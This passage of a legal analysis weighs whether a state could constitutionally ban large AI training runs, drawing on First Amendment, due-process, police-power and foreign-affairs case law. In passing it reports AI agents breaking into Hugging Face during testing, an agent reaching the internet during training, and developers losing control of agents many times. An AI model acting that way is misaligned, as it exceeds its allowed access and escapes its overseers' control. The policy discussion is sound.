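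Judge Conway had only declined to rule in the company's favor at that stage, so her ruling was less firm than headlines such as Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) suggested. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' speech, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

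*Garcia* is of limited use to either side in a dispute over training. The developer's argument mostly fails if outputs are not speech, because training matters to free speech only through what the model later produces. Even if outputs are speech, the developer must still show that training the model is speech too. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect model-written text as the speech of the person using the model, but under the model statute that person could still use every existing model and any model a company trained elsewhere.

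The other important ruling concerned compelled disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI available to the public in California to post a summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as its sources, its copyright status and whether it includes personal information. xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) includes extracts from his order, in which he reasoned that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He therefore applied a form of intermediate scrutiny, which requires California to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility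 of prevailing" but not a likelihood, so the law stayed in force.

Bernal did not decide whether training is speech. AB 2013 requires companies to disclose information but does not limit what they train, whereas a training ban would not compel any disclosure. Part of his reasoning would still help a state, because he found nothing in AB 2013's text to suggest that California wanted to influence what xAI's models produce, and the same is true of the model statute. But he also thought that AB 2013, a modest transparency law, might eventually fail. That should worry a state planning a far more drastic law, which could face a similar test.

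xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied in July that the required facts are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The advocacy group behind CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), which supports the law, expected an opinion later in the year. A broad ruling that developers speak through their choice of training data would help a company that challenged a ban. The appeals court could easily avoid the subject by deciding only whether the disclosures are commercial.

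### The draft card test

If a court found that training has an expressive side, it would probably turn to *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and federal law made destroying the card a crime. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the law met four requirements:

- The government had the power to pass it.
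- It furthered an important or substantial interest.
- That interest was unrelated to suppressing free expression.
- It restricted expression no more than was essential to the interest.

The model statute meets the requirement of power if the state's police power extends to prohibition, as *Mugler* and *Ferguson* indicate.

Preventing mass casualties is a substantial interest, but the state would have to show more than that. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court's lead opinion required the government to show that the harms were real and that the law would relieve them directly and materially. The state could prove that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and that another agent got onto the internet during training, but not that a larger model would kill anyone. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) makes that gap less serious. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld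 a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, without requiring proof that China had already exploited users' data. However, the justices relied partly on the deference that courts owe to Congress and the president on national security, which a state legislature can't expect.

The possibility of relocation weakens the state's case more here than under rational-basis review. If a company could move its run to Nevada in three weeks and Californians were using the model by spring, the ban would hardly reduce the danger materially. The state would need evidence for benefits that it could merely suggest under rational-basis review, such as proof that moving is slow because other data centres have no spare capacity. Such evidence may exist, but a legislature should collect it before voting.

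Whether the interest is unrelated to expression depends on what harm the legislature wants to prevent. Gregory Johnson also burned an object in protest, an American flag, and in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) the Supreme Court held that Texas could not punish him for it. The government had wanted draft cards kept intact so that the draft would run smoothly. Texas wanted to protect the flag's meaning, which burning a flag threatens only by sending a message. The acts were similar, but the cases came out differently because the governments had different reasons for punishing them.

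A training ban could fail in the same way if the legislature justified it by finding that larger models would persuade voters too effectively, spread false claims about vaccines or promote offensive ideas. Because each of those harms works through what people read and come to believe, a court would treat the ban as a restriction on content, apply strict scrutiny and almost certainly strike it down, even if its operative text were identical to the model statute. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts them down is different because it does harm without persuading anyone.

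Biological weapons fall between these examples. A model could cause harm by designing and ordering a virus itself, which is action, or by explaining the procedure to a terrorist, which is communication. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, but it applied a more demanding test than *O'Brien*'s because the advice itself was speech. A careful legislature would therefore justify a training ban mainly by the risks of loss of control and attacks on computers. Its formal findings would matter more than a senator's angry speech. In *O'Brien*, the Court refused to treat some legislators' motives as a reason to strike down a law, but in *Sorrell* it used Vermont's written findings as evidence that the state objected to the drug companies' message.

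The hardest requirement to meet is that the ban fit the danger. Under *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a state need not choose the least restrictive rule, but it may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's 35-foot buffer zone around abortion clinics because the state had not shown that it had seriously tried less intrusive measures. A developer would ask why the state had not first required the monitoring and network limits that OpenAI itself said would have caught the July agents. California could at least answer that it had tried a transparency law and that serious incidents followed, but a state that had never regulated AI could not.

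The exemptions for existing models, small additions and smaller runs improve the ban's fit, as does leaving everyone free to publish research. A state with a good evidentiary record might win under *O'Brien*. On the evidence of 2026 alone, the developer would have a better than even chance of defeating the ban under this requirement, mainly because nobody has yet shown that well-enforced testing rules would fail.

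### Is there a right to do research?

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on some experiments at Harvard and MIT with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Residents feared that a modified microbe might escape. A board of citizens studied the risks, and in early 1977 the city allowed the experiments under strict safety rules. This is a closer precedent for a conditional moratorium than most because the city restricted the experiments themselves over a speculative danger, but no court reviewed the restriction.

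The law professor John Robertson defended scientists in the same controversy. In *The Scientist's Right to Research* (1977), he argued that freedom to publish would mean little if the government could stop people from discovering anything to publish, so the First Amendment must also protect research as a precondition of speech. In his view, a state could regulate the methods of research to prevent injury, but it could not forbid research out of dislike for what scientists might learn.

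Under Robertson's distinction, the model statute looks mostly like a rule about methods. The state objects to a dangerous product, much as Florida objects to an enhanced virus. But an AI model's weights also contain a great deal of knowledge, and some of the danger comes from that knowledge, so a developer could argue that the state is in fact suppressing a discovery.

Later writers doubted that the right exists in any strong form. Gary Francione argued in *Experimentation and the Marketplace Theory of the First Amendment* (1987) that the usual defence of free speech as a marketplace of ideas does not make experiments protected speech. Cass Sunstein concluded in 2002 that the Constitution does not protect a right to clone. The Supreme Court had already rejected a similar argument in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), where Louis Zemel claimed a First Amendment right to visit Cuba and learn about conditions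 there. Chief Justice Earl Warren answered that almost any restriction on action reduces the flow of information. He gave the example of a ban on entering the White House without permission, which has that effect but does not violate the First Amendment.

A more recent case, *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), would help developers. The Seventh Circuit protected people who wanted to record police officers in public, using the same reasoning as Robertson's: a right to publish a recording means little without a right to make it. But recording the police with a phone endangers no one, whereas the state would say that training frontier AI endangers people.

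A legislature should therefore not extend its ban to publication. In 1979, a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint of this kind, lawful only if publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Under the model statute, a scientist could publish complete instructions for a training run of 10²⁷ operations but could not carry out the run in the state.

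Even with this distinction, the ban would hinder science. Some facts about very large models, including how to control them, may be available only to someone who has trained one. The statute's ban ends when the agency finds, on published evidence, that such training is safe, but until then no one in the state may produce the most direct evidence. The agency would have to rely on smaller models and on work done elsewhere. A narrow licence for supervised safety experiments would answer part of this objection and would also improve the ban's fit under *O'Brien*.

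### Four bans on "experimentation"

A ban would also be void for vagueness under the Due Process Clause if ordinary people could not understand what it prohibits, or if it gave police and prosecutors so little guidance that they could enforce it as they like. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in economic rules, because businesses can study the law and ask officials what it means. They tolerate less when the penalties are criminal or the law might discourage people from exercising a constitutional right. A developer who won on free speech would therefore have a stronger vagueness argument.

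The most instructive cases concern fetal research. After *Roe v. Wade*, several states made it a crime to experiment on fetuses or fetal tissue, and federal courts struck down four of these laws because doctors could not tell what counted as an experiment.

Louisiana forbade experiments on a fetus unless they were therapeutic for it. In *Margaret S. v. Edwards* (1986), the Fifth Circuit found that doctors could not reliably separate experiments from tests, since every standard test was once experimental and a doctor may learn something from any treatment. Aaron Lifchez, a fertility doctor, feared that a similar Illinois law covered techniques he used to help patients conceive, and in *Lifchez v. Hartigan* (1990) a federal judge agreed that the law was too vague. The judge noted that "experimentation" might mean pure research, a procedure with unpredictable results, any departure from current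 practice, a clinic's first attempt at something, or routine treatment of a new patient.

Utah tried to help doctors by expressly allowing tests for genetic defects. A trial judge tried to save the law by confining "experimentation" to procedures that offered the mother and fetus no therapeutic benefit. The Tenth Circuit refused to rewrite the statute for the legislature in *Jane L. v. Bangerter* (1995). It also thought "benefit" was unclear, because a test might help a woman only in a later pregnancy. Arizona's law covered "experimentation" and "investigation" on tissue from abortions, with an exception for "routine" pathological examinations. Doctors challenged the law, as did patients with Parkinson's disease who hoped for treatments using the tissue. The Ninth Circuit struck it down in *Forbes v. Napolitano* (2000), partly because a procedure that is experimental one year may be routine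 a few years later.

Judges were stricter in these cases because abortion was then a constitutional right, and *Dobbs* has since removed that reason. But the central problem with the statutes remains, which is that each legislature threatened professionals with prison using an everyday word for a category the professionals themselves could not define. A ban on "dangerous AI experiments" would have the same problem.

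### Three ways to define the forbidden model

A compute threshold is much clearer. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would know that it exceeds 10²⁶. Runs near the threshold are harder to classify because engineers count operations in different ways. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which can add about a third to the work. A run that needs 8 × 10²⁵ operations without recalculation would then take about 1.07 × 10²⁶. Developers would also want to know whether to count a crashed run, or the operations another model used to write the training data.

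These questions should not invalidate the statute. Its text covers the operations a run uses, so the repeated calculations count, and the agency could settle the other questions by rule. The felony applies only to knowing violations, which protects a company that makes an honest mistake. Bernal's order on AB 2013 also supports the statute, because developers use "training run" as easily as xAI seemed to use "dataset." xAI had objected that the law left "dataset" undefined, but the judge observed that the company seemed to use the word "with ease" throughout its own complaint, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

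The condition for ending the ban, that companies can train without a "serious risk" of disaster, is far less precise. But it guides the agency's decision and does not define a crime, so its vagueness matters mainly when a court reviews that decision.

"Superintelligence" would be a risky term to use in defining a crime. If the law banned systems that exceed human ability across most cognitive tasks, a developer would have to ask which humans, which tasks and how many tasks. A model might outscore nearly every doctor on written examinations and still manage a hospital ward badly, and prosecutors could disagree about whether the ban covered it. A legislature could be more precise by naming 50 occupations, specifying a test for each and banning any model that beat the median professional in 40 of them. But the company could run those tests only after training the model, when it would be too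 late to avoid committing the crime.

"Capable of escaping human control" may be a worse definition, although it sounds more concrete. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If every such episode is an escape, the definition covers models that companies already run. If an escape means that nobody can ever shut the model down, no known model qualifies, and the state could prove its case only when it was too late to prevent the escape. "Capable" is just as uncertain, because whether a model can escape may depend on how well its network is secured.

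The Supreme Court struck down a comparable phrase in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal sentencing law added years in prison for earlier crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, and judges had to estimate that risk for an imagined typical version of the crime. Justice Scalia thought this hopelessly uncertain, but he accepted that a jury can usually judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. A state could therefore define escape as an event, such as a model copying its own weights to a computer outside the developer's network without permission. It could then require the company to halt any training run where this happens, and keep the compute threshold as the rule that applies before a run begins.

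## The claim that a state is protecting the whole world

Supporters of a training ban usually say it would protect all of humanity, because the catastrophe they fear would not stop at a state border. A California legislator might vote for a ban to protect people in Lagos and Jakarta as well as in Fresno. A developer's lawyer would reply that the police power lets a state protect only its own people.

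A legislature could have three different purposes for such a ban. It could be protecting the state's residents, who would die with everyone else in a worldwide catastrophe. It could be refusing to host an activity it thinks is wrong, even if other places allow it. Or it could be protecting people outside the state for their own sake. Courts have treated these purposes differently, though drafters could easily put all three into one sentence of findings.

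Under rational-basis review, the ban needs only one conceivable legitimate purpose, so the state wins if any of these purposes is enough. The differences between them matter more when a judge weighs the ban's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, because the judge must decide whose benefits count.

### Residents who share the danger

In the early 1900s, sulphurous gas from copper works in Tennessee drifted into Georgia and damaged forests and crops. Georgia asked Tennessee for help, got none, and sued the copper companies in the U.S. Supreme Court. Although the state owned very little of the affected land, Justice Holmes wrote for the Court in *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907) that a state has an interest of its own "in all the earth and air within its domain". He also gave little weight to the losses an injunction would cause. Georgia could decide for itself whether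 it was doing its own citizens more harm than good, and the Court would accept "the possible disaster to those outside the state" as a consequence.

A state defending a training ban could use both points. It has an interest in its residents' survival that does not depend on owning anything, and it may accept losses that fall partly on outsiders. Its position would be simpler than that of Georgia, which had to go to court because it could not legislate for Tennessee. But Georgia had better evidence. Nobody denied that the works produced the gas, and Holmes found proof that the fumes were causing and threatening damage on a considerable scale. Justice Harlan concurred only because Georgia had proved its case as any private party would have to, and he objected to giving a state special treatment.

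A state may have its own interest in preventing an AI catastrophe even though the whole world shares the risk. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning about climate change in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where it had to decide whether Massachusetts had enough at stake to sue the federal government for not regulating greenhouse gases from new cars. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a majority of five, reasoned that Massachusetts was losing coastline to the rising sea, and that its interest was no smaller because other places faced the same risks. The federal government had also argued that regulating American cars would achieve little while emissions grew in China and India. Stevens answered that a cut in American emissions would slow the global increase whatever happened elsewhere, and that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real".

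The Montana Supreme Court's *Held v. State of Montana* (2024) deals more directly with small contributions. Sixteen young people, aged between 2 and 18 when they sued, challenged a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. An earlier version had stopped the agencies from considering any effects beyond Montana's borders. The state argued that reducing its own emissions would not solve the problem if the rest of the world kept emitting. The court ruled for the plaintiffs by 6 to 1. Chief Justice Mike McGrath compared the state's argument to a child's excuse that everyone else had jumped off a bridge, and wrote that the plaintiffs could enforce their rights "without requiring everyone else to stop jumping off bridges" (Associated Press, 2024).

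*Held* is persuasive but limited. The court applied the right to "a clean and healthful environment" in Montana's constitution, which has no federal equivalent. The young plaintiffs also wanted the state to do more about a global danger, whereas an AI developer challenging a ban would want it to do less. *Massachusetts v. EPA* is limited too, because it concerned who may sue, not what a state may ban. Still, if a state has enough at stake to sue over its share of a global harm, it would be odd to hold that it has no legitimate interest in reducing that harm by regulating its own territory. Protecting residents from a worldwide catastrophe is almost certainly a legitimate purpose.

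The climate comparison is weaker on whether the ban would work. If a power station in Montana closes and nothing replaces it, the atmosphere contains less carbon dioxide than it otherwise would. But if a developer moves a training run from Montana to Wyoming, it still produces the same model. The climate cases therefore help a state only if its ban removes part of the danger rather than moving it elsewhere.

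### Refusing to take part

A moral refusal does not depend on what happens elsewhere. The best example is *Cavel International, Inc. v. Madigan* (Posner 2007), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. Cavel, a Belgian-owned company, slaughtered 40,000 to 60,000 horses a year in DeKalb, Illinois, and exported all of the meat to countries such as Belgium, France and Japan. In May 2007 Illinois banned the slaughter of horses for human consumption. Cavel had about 60 employees and said it would have to close.

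Cavel argued that the ban served no purpose, since old horses would die anyway. Judge Richard Posner replied that an owner who could not sell a horse for slaughter might keep it longer, and that states may prolong the lives of animals their people like. Even if no horse lived longer, he wrote, a state may "within reason" express disgust at what people do with the dead. There would be an uproar if Chicago restaurants served cat and dog steaks, he observed, even though shelters already put down millions of stray cats and dogs. He acknowledged that a follower of John Stuart Mill would disapprove of such a law, but said American governments do not have to follow Mill.

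The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Opinio Juris' *Horsemeat Export Bans, the WTO, and the Foreign Commerce Clause* (2007) called it "especially ill-informed and badly written", and Posner was "not entirely happy" with the result, because the law burdened foreign shareholders and consumers who had no influence in Illinois politics. Illinois had also banned the import and export of horse meat for human consumption, but Export Law Blog's *One Man’s Meat Is Another Man’s Forbidden Export* points out that Posner avoided ruling on that part of the statute. The model statute resembles the part he upheld, because it forbids production in the state without restricting trade. A state that tried to stop companies from exporting finished weights would have a much weaker legal case.

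States have also banned products from animals that live far away. In *Palladio v. Diamond* (1970), a federal court upheld New York's ban on selling the skins of certain endangered animals, many of which had never lived in New York. The judge reasoned that destroying wildlife in one part of the world may affect the health and welfare of people in distant parts, so New York was partly protecting New Yorkers. In *Chinatown Neighborhood Association v. Harris* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld California's ban on selling or possessing shark fins, including fins from sharks caught in foreign waters. It accepted preventing cruelty and protecting wildlife as legitimate local concerns.

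In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let stand a voter-approved California law that banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so the law mainly affected pigs in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a part of his opinion that two other justices joined, described the law as serving Californians' own moral and health interests. On this view, the law protects California voters' wish not to take part in cruelty, even if the pigs are raised elsewhere. Gorsuch thought judges had no way to weigh that interest against farmers' costs and should leave the choice to voters.

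A legislature could describe a training ban in the same terms. It might find that companies training these models are risking other people's lives without their consent, and declare that the state will not provide land, electricity and legal protection for it. That purpose would remain valid even if every developer were shown to have moved to Nevada, just as Illinois's purpose remained valid even though every horse might still die. It would also suit people who object to building any successor to humanity, even a safe one.

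However, the Supreme Court held in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) that a majority's belief that gay sex was immoral did not justify making it a crime. That case involved intimate personal liberty, which an AI company cannot claim, and *Cavel* upheld the horse slaughter ban four years later. But disgust at eating horses is old and widespread, while plenty of people admire AI research. If a court treated training as expression, a moral objection to the model would also look much like an objection to what the model might output. A state could therefore reasonably offer the moral claim as a second purpose for the statute, but would be unwise to rely on it alone.

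### Protecting outsiders for their own sake

A developer would most often quote *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). MITE, a company based in Connecticut, wanted to take over Chicago Rivet by offering to buy shares directly from its shareholders. Illinois law let a state official delay such an offer nationwide, or block it if he thought it unfair. Only 27 percent of Chicago Rivet's shareholders lived in Illinois, and the law could have applied to a company with no Illinois shareholders. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down. In a passage that five justices joined, Justice Byron White wrote that "the State has no legitimate interest in protecting nonresident shareholders", so nothing weighed in the law's favour insofar as it burdened transactions outside Illinois.

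That sentence can't be extended literally from shareholders to people in general, because it would then rule out any law designed to help outsiders. If a man in Reno posts poisoned chocolates to a family in Ohio, Nevada may prosecute him although nobody in Nevada was ever in danger. A state may also stop a telephone fraudster who calls only people in other states. White was discussing a sale between, say, a buyer in Connecticut and a shareholder in Oregon. Illinois wanted to protect the Oregonian by controlling a transaction that had nothing to do with Illinois.

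Later decisions support the narrower reading. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Indiana takeover law that also protected nonresident shareholders. The argument from *MITE* failed because the law covered only companies incorporated in Indiana with a substantial number of shareholders there. In *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1999), the California Supreme Court considered a state law against manipulating share prices. It acknowledged that a state may not offset a burden on interstate commerce by citing the law's protection of nonresident shareholders. But California was regulating fraud within the state, and its interest in preventing that fraud and keeping its capital market honest clearly outweighed any indirect burden on sales elsewhere.

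The model statute is closer to *Diamond* than to *MITE* because it forbids computation on chips in the state. A broader version that stopped people in California from directing runs in Texas would be closer to *MITE*. The developer could still object that *Diamond* involved fraud, which is wrong everywhere, and that a dishonest market harms California itself, whereas many states welcome frontier training. The state would then have to justify the ban as protecting its own residents or as its own refusal to take part, which are the other two claims.

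*MITE* is most likely to hurt the state's case when a court weighs the ban's benefits against its burdens. A judge could accept that the ban is lawful in principle and still refuse to count the foreigners it might save, while counting the losses of developers and customers across the country. How much this matters depends on what share of the benefit goes to the state's own residents.

### What relocation does to the benefit

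Suppose a ban cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, an illustrative number, since nobody can estimate the real one. On average, the ban would save 3,900 people in a state of 39 million, about the population of California, and 820,000 people among the world's roughly 8.2 billion. The state's residents would receive about 0.5 percent of the benefit, while the state would bear most of the cost in lost jobs, investment and tax revenue.

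The benefit to residents could still justify a large cost. American regulators often value preventing one death at about $13 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worthwhile, so preventing 3,900 deaths would be worth about $51 billion. A legislator who cared only about residents should therefore vote for a ban that cost the state $20 billion, and *MITE* would make no difference to the result. If the ban cost $100 billion, that legislator should vote against it, and only the 820,000 could justify it.

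These figures assume that the banned training stops. If half of it moves somewhere equally safe, the ban saves half as many people, and if all of it moves, the ban saves nobody. The result is worse if the new location is less safe. Let *r* be the share of training that moves and *k* the danger of a run in the new location relative to the same run in the state. The ban then reduces the risk by 1/10,000 × (1 − *rk*). The table gives the expected lives saved when runs in the new location are equally dangerous (*k* = 1) and when they are 50 percent more dangerous (*k* = 1.5).

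| Share of training that moves | Residents saved, equally careful host | People saved worldwide, equally careful host | Residents saved, less careful host | People saved worldwide, less careful host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,900 | 820,000 | 3,900 | 820,000 |
| 50 percent | 1,950 | 410,000 | 975 | 205,000 |
| 90 percent | 390 | 82,000 | −1,365 | −287,000 |
| All | 0 | 0 | −1,950 | −410,000 |

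If training moves to the less careful host, the ban does more harm than good once more than two-thirds of it has moved. Even if the host is equally careful, the $20 billion ban stops being worthwhile, counting only the benefits to residents, once about 61 percent has moved.

After Illinois and Texas closed the last American horse slaughterhouses, almost all of the trade moved to Canada and Mexico. The U.S. Government Accountability Office reported in *Horse Welfare* (2011) that dealers sent nearly 138,000 American horses there for slaughter in 2010, about as many as American plants had killed before they closed. The horses travelled farther and lost the protection of American humane slaughter rules, so Illinois may have made things worse for them even though it ended slaughter within its own borders.

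Frontier training could move more easily than horses in some ways, because a company can copy a half-trained model over a network, but the company still needs somewhere to run it. A developer could switch within days if it already had spare chips in another state. If every suitable data centre was full, it would have to build one, and getting enough electricity can take years. xAI said it built its first Memphis data centre in 122 days, which is unusually fast, but it was converting an existing factory.

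Much of the largest AI infrastructure is already outside California. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2, in the Memphis area, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. OpenAI's main Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon built a very large site for Anthropic in Indiana. Meta and Microsoft chose Ohio, Louisiana, Wisconsin and Georgia for some of their biggest projects. A California ban that applied only to chips in the state would probably interrupt little frontier training, so the 1 in 10,000 in the example is a favourable assumption for California.

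A ban in Tennessee or Texas would interrupt more training. But Tennessee has only about 7 million people, so its residents would receive less than 0.1 percent of the worldwide benefit. The states best placed to stop frontier training have the least reason to do it for their own residents, and they would lose the investment that brought the data centres there.

It is not obvious that training would move to a less careful host, as it does in the table. A developer that moved from Texas to Oklahoma would take its engineers, safety staff and procedures with it. A move abroad would be more worrying if a foreign government could access the model's weights or if American investigators could not inspect the site. Federal limits on exporting advanced chips might slow such a move, but the state would not control those limits.

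A state could try to keep training from moving to other states by having its ban take effect only after they pass similar ones. In 2013 Connecticut passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, to take effect only after four other states had passed similar laws, including at least one of Connecticut's neighbours, and northeastern states with a combined population of 20 million had joined. Not enough states did so before Congress passed a national labelling law in 2016. A training ban with a similar trigger would reduce relocation within the country, but it would have no effect until enough other states acted. Without the trigger, almost all the training could move elsewhere, so a legislature would have to choose between acting alone with little effect and waiting for states that may never join.

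### Should states govern only uses?

Several critics think states should not regulate AI development. FEE's *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2026), by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier and the law student Antoine Langrée, uses quarantine as its model of a proper police-power law. A quarantine applies to people in the state or coming into it, and it directly reduces a known danger to residents. Frazier and Langrée think AI safety laws usually fail that test because they regulate laboratories before anyone has used the product in the state and give residents protection that is "diffuse at best".

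Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) propose a similar division in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They want Congress to govern the national AI market and the states to police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so would benefit from the rule they recommend. The White House took much the same position in March 2026. Its framework for Congress recommended that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but should keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*.

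This division makes sense for most of the harm AI does today, which states already pursue under their general laws. But the Constitution does not limit states to regulating uses. Iowa closed Kidd's distillery and Illinois closed Cavel's slaughterhouse, even though the customers were elsewhere.

The quarantine comparison also helps Frazier and Langrée less than it seems to. If Colorado detains a man with a deadly infection who is about to fly from Denver to Chicago, it mostly protects people in Illinois, but hardly anyone would say that Colorado had exceeded its police power. Their argument is stronger where they describe quarantines as "known solutions to real threats", because a training ban is an untested response to a disputed threat. That difference would not defeat the ban under rational-basis review, but it is a good reason for a legislator to hesitate.

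Perault and Ramaswamy's most serious objections do not apply to the model statute. They object that a California bill on automated decisions could impose duties on a developer who trains a model in Washington State and never does business in California. They also object that New York's RAISE Act could cover an out-of-state developer because an unrelated person later used its model in New York. The model statute would impose no duties on a company with no chips in the state. The ban restricts local companies far more drastically than those laws do, but its reach is much more clearly limited to the state.

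A rule about uses would not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face either, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Testing is part of development, so a legislature that strictly followed the critics' division between development and use would have to leave testing to Congress too.

The White House's framework would leave local authorities free to decide where data centres go. Oddly, a county could then refuse a data centre because it would be noisy, but the state could not allow the building and forbid one dangerous use of it. Congress can draw the line there, and whether it has done so is a question of statutory preemption. The framework doesn't displace state law, because it only recommends legislation.

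### One state and a national policy

Perault and Ramaswamy also fear that a few large states could decide which products the whole country gets. People elsewhere cannot vote for or against those states' legislators. The objection is fair on democratic grounds, and Posner had the same concern about Cavel's foreign customers.

The argument that a state ban sets national policy is in tension with the argument that developers can relocate. If developers can easily move a banned training run to another state, the first state has not set national policy. If they cannot, the ban does affect the whole country, but it also reduces the danger. A developer may argue both points in the alternative, but the more convincing one is, the less convincing the other becomes.

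*Ross* suggests how the Supreme Court would approach the issue. According to Perault and Ramaswamy, the Court stressed that pig farmers could change all their operations, separate the pork meant for California, or leave the Californian market. An AI developer would have fewer choices within the state, but it could easily train elsewhere and keep selling to everyone. Four dissenting justices would have let the pork producers pursue their claim, partly because the law affected farmers who did not sell to California at all. The training ban would have less effect outside the state, unless the state had so many chips that closing them to frontier training delayed every new model.

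In *Cavel*, Posner discussed a similar situation, in which a state with a near monopoly of some raw material could tax it heavily and customers elsewhere would pay without having any say. Courts find such laws harder to judge. By the time he wrote, Cavel owned the only horse slaughterhouse left in the country, so Illinois's ban in effect ended the industry for everyone, but he still upheld it. No state now hosts most of the world's frontier training, but one that did would face a harder case, because the losses would be enormous and would reach nearly every industry.

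### Foreign affairs

A developer could argue that any state law aimed at a global danger intrudes on the federal government's control of foreign policy. The Supreme Court has struck down state laws on that basis, but in all three leading cases the states were passing judgment on events or governments abroad.

In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), residents of East Germany stood to inherit property from a relative in Oregon. An Oregon statute let foreigners inherit only if, among other things, their government would not confiscate the property. Judges applying the statute had to decide how communist governments treated people, and some judges had been openly hostile to those governments. The Supreme Court held that Oregon was conducting foreign policy through its probate courts.

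In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, which was under military rule. Congress then passed its own sanctions, which the president could tighten or lift. The Court ruled unanimously that the state law undermined the president's ability to bargain. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families. The president had already made agreements with Germany and other countries that favoured voluntary settlements. The Court held 5–4 that California's law conflicted with that policy.

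The model statute doesn't mention any foreign country. It treats a Chinese company's training run in Ohio the same as an American company's, and a judge could apply it without evaluating a foreign government. Its effects abroad would result from a general rule about conduct within the state. The majority in *Garamendi* also suggested that a state acting in its traditional field deserves more leeway than one with no serious local purpose, and industrial safety is a very traditional field of state regulation.

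A legislature could lose much of this advantage through careless drafting. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit struck down a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide and their heirs extra time to claim on insurance policies. States normally regulate insurance, but the judges concluded that California's real purpose was to take a position on a sensitive foreign question. A training ban would invite the same conclusion if its findings listed slowing China's military or pushing the federal government into a treaty as goals, and even more so if it exempted companies from friendly countries.

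A state's global aims have not been enough on their own to invalidate its laws. California linked its market in carbon permits to Quebec's, and in 2019 the Trump administration sued, claiming that this interfered with foreign policy after the president decided to leave the Paris climate agreement. A federal judge in Sacramento ruled for California in 2020. If a state may coordinate its climate programme with a Canadian province, it should be able to restrict computation on its own territory, which involves no dealings with a foreign government.

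The most relevant federal diplomacy is with China. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026 the United States announced a channel with Beijing for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on "super intelligence." The federal government could argue that a state ban weakens its position in those talks, because the president cannot offer to limit training that a state has already stopped. *Crosby* gives that argument some support. But a dialogue creates no rule for a state law to contradict, whereas the Massachusetts law in that case conflicted with sanctions that Congress had passed, and California's insurance law conflicted with signed agreements.

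The answer could change if the talks succeed, depending on what the agreement says. If the two governments agreed that each would allow a limited number of supervised runs and let the other inspect them, a state that banned every covered run at one of the agreed sites would be obstructing the agreement. If they agreed only to a maximum size for training runs, a state could set a lower maximum without stopping either country from keeping its promise. The agreement's legal form would also matter. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that a president could not make Texas reopen a criminal case simply by issuing a memorandum about the country's treaty obligations.

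Diplomatic complaints could also strengthen a challenge. In *Cavel*, the Belgian foreign minister had written to the governor of Illinois to ask about the bill but had not opposed it, and the State Department had stayed silent. Posner thought the case would have been harder if European governments had protested and the State Department had filed a brief against the law. A state that banned frontier training in 2027 should expect such a brief. The brief would carry some weight, but in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994) the Supreme Court upheld a California tax on multinational companies despite years of foreign protests, partly because Congress had repeatedly considered the issue and declined to act.

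### The climate case before the Supreme Court

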